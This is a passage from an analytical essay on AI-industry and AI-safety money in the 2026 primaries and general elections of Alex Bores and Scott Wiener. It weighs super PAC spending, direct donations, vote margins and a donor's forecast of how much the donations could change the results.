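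Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the network might have done better to support Bores. He reasoned that the moratorium Lasher wanted on new data centres could hurt the industry more than anything Bores had proposed. In his victory speech, quoted by Fortune (2026), Lasher told the two AI companies involved that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you".

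In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his contest for the state Senate on the same day. Earlier in the year, the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he responded by making AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money" an issue in his campaign. He said he would keep working on AI laws. Fiefia, a Republican, took a considerable risk in defying a Republican administration, but he was running for state office and did not face an $8 million campaign.

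Carson called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" and "a strategic victory" because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed this, telling Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Carson did have a strong incentive to describe an expensive loss favorably.

Still, a legislator considering an AI bill could draw a more useful lesson from Bores's race than from Porter's. Bores's supporters far outspent those opposing him, and he came much closer to winning than most people had expected. The industry's warning would deter legislators much less if anyone it attacked could expect that kind of help. But the help came from a few very large donors, who may not pay for it every time.

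### How rivals used his support against him

The help also let opponents attack Bores as the candidate with corporate backing. Leading the Future had made this argument from the start. In June, Vlasto said that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress, just as the network had predicted. One Think Big advertisement called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

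His rivals repeated the charge in a televised debate on 4 June. Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story". According to Lasher, Bores talked about the AI company that was spending millions to defeat him, but not about Anthropic, which was spending a million dollars to elect him, or the "crypto billionaire" who was spending $3.5 million. The money Lasher attributed to Anthropic came from Public First's network, not directly from the company, and there was far more of it than he said. Lasher was himself receiving help from a billionaire, Michael Bloomberg.

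Jack Schlossberg attacked the law as well as the money. He argued that Bores's AI rules were "a dream come true" for technology companies because the rules would give them too much control. In another exchange he told Bores, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," and said the fight had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. This was clever because it recast Bores's best story, that the industry feared him as a regulator, as a quarrel between two rich companies.

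Bores answered by tying his critics to Trump. "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" he said during the debate, adding that "Trump disinformation" was coming from inside the party. In a statement to the Associated Press, he said that teachers, technology workers, AI safety advocates and progressive activists had united behind him, so the contest was "one ideology versus another" and had little to do with competition between companies. Carson similarly called it a fight between "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters.

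The advertising made it harder for voters to judge between these accounts. During a break in the debate, three of the five commercials were about Bores. Think Big's ad came first. The next imitated the super PAC, with a robotic voice that said it had been "designed to destroy Alex Bores", and another presented him as a champion of the working class. George Conway, also on stage, compared the evening to a "triangular firing squad".

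Direct gifts gave opponents less to attack. Bores's campaign had to defend the money from Berkeley, which supported the idea that outsiders were choosing the district's congressman. But in the debate Lasher named a company and a billionaire, whose spending was much larger and easier to explain in a sentence than $7,000 gifts from individual engineers.

### Why Wiener and Rutinel faced no similar campaign

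Wiener had a longer record of regulating AI than Bores, yet Transformer's tracker shows no AI super PAC spending against him. Leading the Future does not seem to have fought Rutinel either. In the week between Bores's defeat and the Colorado primary, Carson was still saying he would "welcome another fight" in Rutinel's race. The network did not tell Politico whether it would intervene in other competitive races. According to Bot Mutiny, its only spending on a competitive general election race as of 26 October was in South Carolina.

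The network has not said why it left the two men alone, but the deterrence argument may explain it. Bores was a good person to make an example of because he would probably lose. Wiener was much more likely to win. If the network had spent $8 million against him and he had won, other legislators would have learned that they could survive its attacks.

Wiener's rivals were also unlikely to be any friendlier to the industry than he was. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Lasher was unlikely to be any friendlier than Bores, and the industry opposed Bores anyway.

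Rutinel's primary came a week after Bores's, when the network had already seen the reaction its attacks could provoke. Colorado had also replaced the AI law Rutinel helped to pass, so there was less reason to punish him for it. The technology money in his primary supported him, and Shannon Bird complained about it.

Wiener's critics on the left also objected to his supporters. After the June primary, his campaign sent a fundraising email warning that right-wing groups, corporate PACs and "dark money interests" would spend whatever it took to stop him. Tim Redmond, the founder of 48 Hills, called the warning bizarre in the site's *Wiener claims right-wing dark money is out to prevent him from winning*, pointing out that there was no Republican in the race and that Chan was to Wiener's left on most issues.

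Redmond then went through Wiener's own donors. Chris Larsen had given him $7,000 and put $100,000 into Abundant Future, and Larsen's company had given $5 million to Trump's inauguration. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had given $3,000 to Wiener and $1 million to the inauguration. Dede Wilsey, a property owner who had hosted a fundraiser for Trump, had given Wiener $3,500. By contrast, all the outside money for Chan had come from labour unions.

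Redmond discloses in the column that his daughter worked for Chan's campaign, but the gifts are public record. They show that direct contributions can also become a liability when the donor is famous. Redmond mentioned Altman's $3,000 even though it was less than half of what many Anthropic engineers gave. However, he complained about wealth and ties to Trump and did not mention AI policy. Public First Action's October gift to Abundant Future later confirmed his prediction that Wiener would have the most dark money.

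### A change of tactics for the general election

After the primaries, Leading the Future concentrated on supporting candidates it favored. Days after Bores lost, it announced $600,000 for Jay Feely, a Republican in an Arizona House primary. In July its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that it would keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

The network looked for most of these champions in races they were going to win anyway. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than it had spent on Bores alone, and 69% of that went to uncompetitive races. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and describes how Fairshake uses it. The super PAC spreads fairly small sums across safe seats, which rewards loyal members and produces an impressive win rate. In 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10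 of the 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, so it could have afforded to do more. Rick Claypool, a researcher at Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped them. Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups that had supported Bores, paid for the survey, and people often tell pollsters that they dislike money in politics. Still, the result suggests why a candidate in a close race might not want the network's help.

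Guardrails Alliance tried to exploit this. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported in October that the group was targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. The industry's opponents were now attacking candidates for being supported by AI money, much as Lasher and Schlossberg had attacked Bores.

The network was also losing a major donor. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the network a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Carson had earlier claimed that pressure from Public First's super PACs led OpenAI to distance itself from the network. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal messages and credited the company's own employees. The two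 explanations are compatible, since the fight over Bores made Brockman's donations embarrassing. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First also held back. It spent nothing directly on the general election until late October, and only $1.1 million by October 26, not counting the $3 million for Abundant Future. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, still mocked its rival for "going dark".

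Leading the Future made one large exception for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. It had spent about $2.3 million supporting her by 26 October and $4.8 million by election day. Its total for the general election rose to about $10 million over the same days, so nearly all of its late spending went to her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

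## Did the direct contributions affect the results?

Direct contributions from AI safety donors probably did not change who won in New York or San Francisco. Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, a gap that would have cost roughly $1.5 million to $3.5 million to close, according to Neyman's estimates. Wiener's lead was several times larger than the gifts from AI company employees could plausibly have produced. Rutinel won his primary by about 27 points. Early gifts may have helped make Bores a serious candidate, but several other things may have helped too, and their effects are hard to separate.

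### The margins

Lasher won 39.1% of the vote to about 34% for Bores, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* (2026). City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*, published when nearly all the votes were in, gave Bores 35%. The Information put the gap at 5,000 votes. Those figures imply that between 100,000 and 125,000 people voted, somewhat more than the 90,000 Neyman expected.

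Schlossberg came third with 10.8%, followed by Nina Schwalbe, a health care activist, with 7.1% and Conway with 6.1%. If about a fifth of the people who voted for those three had chosen Bores instead, he would have matched Lasher's vote total.

In San Francisco's June primary, Wiener had 41.3% and Chan 28.6% in an early count, according to KTVU's *Live 2026 election results* (2026). Chan gained a little in later counts and finished 11 points behind. Wiener needed only to come first or second to advance, and he was about 26 points ahead of Chakrabarti, who had nearly 15% in the count ABC7 reported. In November, Wiener led Chan by 55.5% to 44.5% when she conceded, according to Zhou and Rivano Barros.

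### Testing the donors' forecast

Neyman's original case for the effect of advertising relied on a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. Bores lost by about 5,000. On Neyman's figures, even 80 more people giving $3,500 each would not have changed the result.

| | At the October 2025 price | At the April 2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | $700 |
| Cost of 5,000 votes | $1.5m | $3.5m |
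| Extra donors needed, at $3,500 each | about 430 | 1,000 |
| Votes from AI company employees' primary gifts, at most | about 840 | about 360 |

The last row uses $252,800, which is at most what employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave Bores for the primary. Even if all of it had arrived on launch day and received Neyman's full bonus for early money, it would have been worth about 2,100 votes, less than half the gap.

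These calculations assume that the 5,000th extra vote costs no more than the first. It would probably have cost much more, because Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $9 million in the last 18 days and voters had already seen many ads. The calculations also assume that Lasher's supporters would not have responded, although Bloomberg could easily have spent more. On the other hand, Neyman expected most of the extra votes to come from people who would otherwise have chosen another candidate. Each voter who switched from Lasher would have closed the gap by two votes, so if all the extra votes had come from Lasher, half the money would have been enough.

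The price per vote is still a guess, because the result does not show how many votes Bores gained from his advertising. When the effective altruist candidate Carrick Flynn lost in 2022, a commenter quoted in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* pointed out that political scientists usually doubt that donations have much effect.

Chakrabarti's campaign is a good reason to take that view seriously. According to 48 Hills' *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026), he had spent more than $8 million and had 16,000 votes early in the count, which is about $500 a vote. The average fell as officials counted more ballots, but it also includes people who would have voted for him anyway, so it understates what he paid for each vote he gained by spending.

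One defeat is very weak evidence about whether Neyman was right to give Bores a 20% chance, or later 30%. Suppose someone had thought Bores's true chance was equally likely to be 20% or 10%. Bores would lose 80% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so after his defeat that person should think 10% slightly more likely, at 53% to 47%.

Effective altruists had the same argument about Flynn. In *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, one commenter asked whether they should "know better than to update in retrospect based on one highly uncertain datapoint". Someone agreed in a reply that they should not change their minds much about campaign donations.

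The vote shares are slightly more useful evidence than the defeat. Neyman had guessed that Bores would get 25% on average and Lasher 35%. Bores got about ten points more than Neyman guessed, and the race was closer than the typical race in Neyman's model. But Neyman had also expected Leading the Future to spend about $2 million if it got involved, and he had not expected AI to become a main theme of the campaign. Bores may have beaten the forecast for reasons unrelated to the donations Neyman was recommending.

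### What the early money may have done for Bores

Neyman thought more than half the value of a launch-day gift came from making the campaign look strong. The launch went as he had hoped. Bores raised about $1.2 million in roughly his first day, well above Bottcher's state record of $683,000. Lasher took a month to raise about $700,000.

Bottcher left the race in December, possibly in part because he was falling behind, but he also had a state Senate seat to run for. Schlossberg and Conway both joined after the launch, so the early total did not keep strong rivals out. Together they took 17% of the vote.

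Betting prices give a rough idea of how people viewed the launch. On Kalshi, a prediction market that had only just listed Bores, his chance of winning jumped from 8% to 44% after the fundraising news, then fell to 6% the next day. Several weeks later, after Leading the Future announced it would oppose him, it was 10.5%. Prediction markets gave him about 30% by April and 41% shortly before the primary, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*.

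Most of the rise therefore came well after the launch, which fits the view that press coverage, outside spending and the campaign's own work mattered more than the first-day total. That money could still have had a slower effect, since a well-funded campaign can hire staff and seek endorsements months before voters notice.

The endorsements are weak evidence for that slower effect. West Side Spirit reports that Bores had strong union backing, but Neyman had expected this before the campaign raised any money, because Bores already had close ties to unions. Carolyn Maloney, a former member of Congress, made an endorsement that competed with Nadler's, according to Fortune (2026), and joined Bores's supporters on election night. She had lost her seat to Nadler in 2022 after their districts merged, so she had reason to oppose his choice regardless of Bores's fundraising.

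Fundraising might have brought in some undecided politicians, but it was unlikely from the start to win over Lasher's most important supporters, Nadler and Governor Hochul. Lasher had worked for both, and Neyman wrote on launch day that Nadler was likely to endorse Lasher. Hochul and Nadler stood beside Lasher at his victory party.

Outside groups spent about $19 million for Bores and about $18 million against him or for Lasher. If a dollar had the same effect on each side, those sums nearly cancelled out. Bores also had more in direct contributions than Lasher but still lost. Lasher's support from the party establishment is the most obvious explanation, although a dollar spent on television attacks against Bores may have had a very different effect from a dollar spent praising Lasher.

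National attention to AI did not necessarily turn into votes. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39.

Two volunteers who campaigned for Bores on the street described different experiences in the comments on *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. One said that perhaps 90% of the people they spoke to wanted to discuss AI in depth. The other, who had never canvassed before, found that most people who stopped for long wanted to complain about something else, often a local dispute the volunteer knew little about. Both were describing people willing to talk to a stranger on the street, so neither account is much evidence about the average voter.

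Direct contributions did pay for the campaign organisation that used this attention. But much of Bores's money came from people with no known connection to AI safety, and Lasher won after raising about $1 million less. Bores could probably have run a smaller but competent campaign without the AI safety donors.

### Whether Wiener needed the money

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave Wiener about $368,000. That would buy about 3,700 votes at $100 each, the low price Neyman uses for primaries that get little media attention.

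Wiener's lead was much larger. Chakrabarti's 16,000 votes were nearly 15% of an incomplete June count, so more than 100,000 people voted in the primary. Even with the same turnout in November, an 11-point lead would have been over 11,000 votes, and turnout is normally higher in November. The race was not close enough for these gifts to have decided it, although Lotz (2026) calls it tight in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*.

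Early money could also have mattered by keeping rivals out of the race or persuading Pelosi to retire. Pelosi did retire two weeks after Wiener announced, but Neyman had already thought her retirement more likely than not. Chakrabarti was running before Wiener announced, and Chan joined afterwards. Wiener also had about $1 million from earlier fundraising and was well known in the city, so he did not depend on AI safety donors to look like a serious candidate.

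His victory may also have changed AI policy less than it seems, because Chan would probably have voted for many of the same bills. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, reported that the two candidates disagreed about how to regulate the industry but agreed that Congress should do it. Wiener's advantage is that he has written AI bills and negotiated them with the companies and a reluctant governor.

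Since the election, he has asked for more than either of his California bills required. According to Lotz, he called at an event in San Francisco on 3 December for Congress to act within its first 100 days. He wants it to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, until there are strong safeguards, and perhaps permanently. He would also limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research and training, and create "a real regulator". Donors who thought disclosure rules were far too weak now have more reason to value his seat than when he was running on SB 53.

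Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he would seek a place on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He supports mandatory testing and audits, whistleblower protection and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. He opposes any broad federal law that would override state AI laws. The $3 million from Public First Action went to the super PAC Abundant Future, although Newsroom America describes it as money for his campaign. Wiener answered criticism of the gift by saying the group supported him because of his record.

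Neyman had expected Wiener to put housing first in Congress and rated him below Bores partly for that reason. Wiener wrote in November that AI regulation must be one of the new Congress's top priorities, which is a good sign for the AI safety donors, though he has not yet taken office. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, notes that Wiener is joining a Democratic majority that seems ready to regulate AI, but that as a first-term member he is not guaranteed much influence.

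Neyman argued that representatives who raise more money tend to get better committee assignments, and gave this as one reason to donate to Bores even for a general election he was sure to win. The same argument applies to Wiener, but none of the published accounts links his fundraising to a committee assignment.

### What AI policy lost with Bores

Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. After beating Bores, he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda, according to Rogelberg. Bores's defeat may have made very little difference to a donor who cared only about how the district's representative votes on AI.

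In a LessWrong discussion after the primary, one reader who had not known that Lasher co-sponsored the bill wondered whether AI safety advocates had unnecessarily "burned a bridge" by backing his opponent so heavily. Lasher might have been a useful ally, but he now knew who had made his race so difficult.

A reply argued that co-sponsorship showed little except that Lasher supported the bill, which had 34 co-sponsors. Bores, by contrast, had helped to write it and used a great deal of political capital to get it passed. A bill in the New York legislature gets a vote only if the leader of its chamber allows one, so Bores had to persuade the leadership to take up a bill that large technology companies were spending heavily to stop. The reply accepted that opposing Lasher had some downside, but estimated that the benefit of raising Bores's chances from 5% to 30% was more than 100 times as large,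 since Lasher was unlikely to become a leader on AI.

The 25-point rise seems to overstate what donors achieved. Neyman had put Bores's chances at 20% on launch day, and press coverage and super PACs contributed to the later increase. Even so, a much smaller rise could have outweighed the harm of annoying Lasher. If that harm were one hundredth as large as the benefit of a 25-point rise, adding a quarter of a point to Bores's chances would offset it. By Neyman's launch-day estimate, a quarter of a point cost about $21,000.

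Another reader raised the possibility of approaching both candidates. Winners often try to win over their opponents' supporters, though they have less need to in a district as safe as New York's 12th. The reader was unsure whether to contact both candidates before a race or wait until the winner had seen how strong the other side was. If direct donors had given to both candidates, their contributions would have offset each other. Meeting both would have cost almost nothing, and an advocate who had already talked to Lasher might have found it easier to return in July.

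Lasher's record reduces the value of a win for Bores, but how much depends on what Lasher does with the seat. Neyman assumed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. If Lasher makes it 0.5% better, donors lost three-quarters of the benefit they had hoped for. Most of the loss is in work that co-sponsors seldom do, such as drafting a bill, answering hostile questions about it and insisting that party leaders bring it to a vote. Wiener can do some of that work, so Bores's defeat matters less than it would have if Wiener had lost too.

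On 15 September, Bores launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to help Democrats and the advocacy groups they trust agree on an AI agenda. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise $20 million more in 2027, according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026). The $10 million is nearly three times what his congressional campaign had raised by early June, though a nonprofit can accept gifts of any size. The group plans to work in 11 battleground states through organisations already active there.

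Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in a single week, all of them Democrats. That week followed a public resignation at Anthropic that drew attention to AI safety, so the campaign was not the only reason for their interest. Still, the calls suggest the race gave Bores some of the national influence donors had hoped he would gain by winning. Had he won, he could have introduced legislation as well as advised on it.

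### Rival verdicts

Observers disagreed about who had won the fight between the super PACs. The Verge called it a draw in *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026). The Information called it a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, which got the result it wanted but turned what should have been a quiet race into national news. The day before the vote, Kelsey Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that the methods that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry did not work for AI, and that Bores had gained support after the attacks.

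Calvin credited the backlash with helping Bores, and told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear much. But betting prices did not jump suddenly when the group named Bores as its target. If the attacks helped him, they probably did so over several months, as news coverage built up and other groups defended him.

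Carson called the loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory. Kovacevich's charge that this was spin is fair as far as the seat is concerned. He told Rogelberg that Public First's side had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". They could not say that in June, but they could five months later, when Wiener won a race in which he had started well ahead.

He was more cautious about the larger contest, saying it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure. Carson had a better case on fundraising, but the money he meant came mostly from a few very large gifts to super PACs, so it is weak evidence about the people who gave $3,500 or $7,000.

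The industry suffered further losses in November, but they did not settle the argument. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. AI policy explains few of these defeats, because more than $64 million of the super PACs' spending was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio Senate race, and Democrats did well across the country.

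Public First's network had mixed results. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, in his primary, but he lost the general election. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, who lost to Rutinel.

Neyman does not seem to have published a review of his forecast since the primary. *Coming around to political donations*, written while the race was still open, describes one donor's reasons for giving. The donor had read about the campaign, talked to friends and met Bores briefly in New York. They were reassured that voters had already elected him once, which they saw as a way to avoid repeating earlier mistakes. They gave to Bores and then to several other candidates recommended by Neyman's group, the Secure AI Project and others, and concluded that political donations should become their main form of giving. The prediction site Manifold then gave Bores a 42% chance of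 winning, so the donor already knew he would probably lose.
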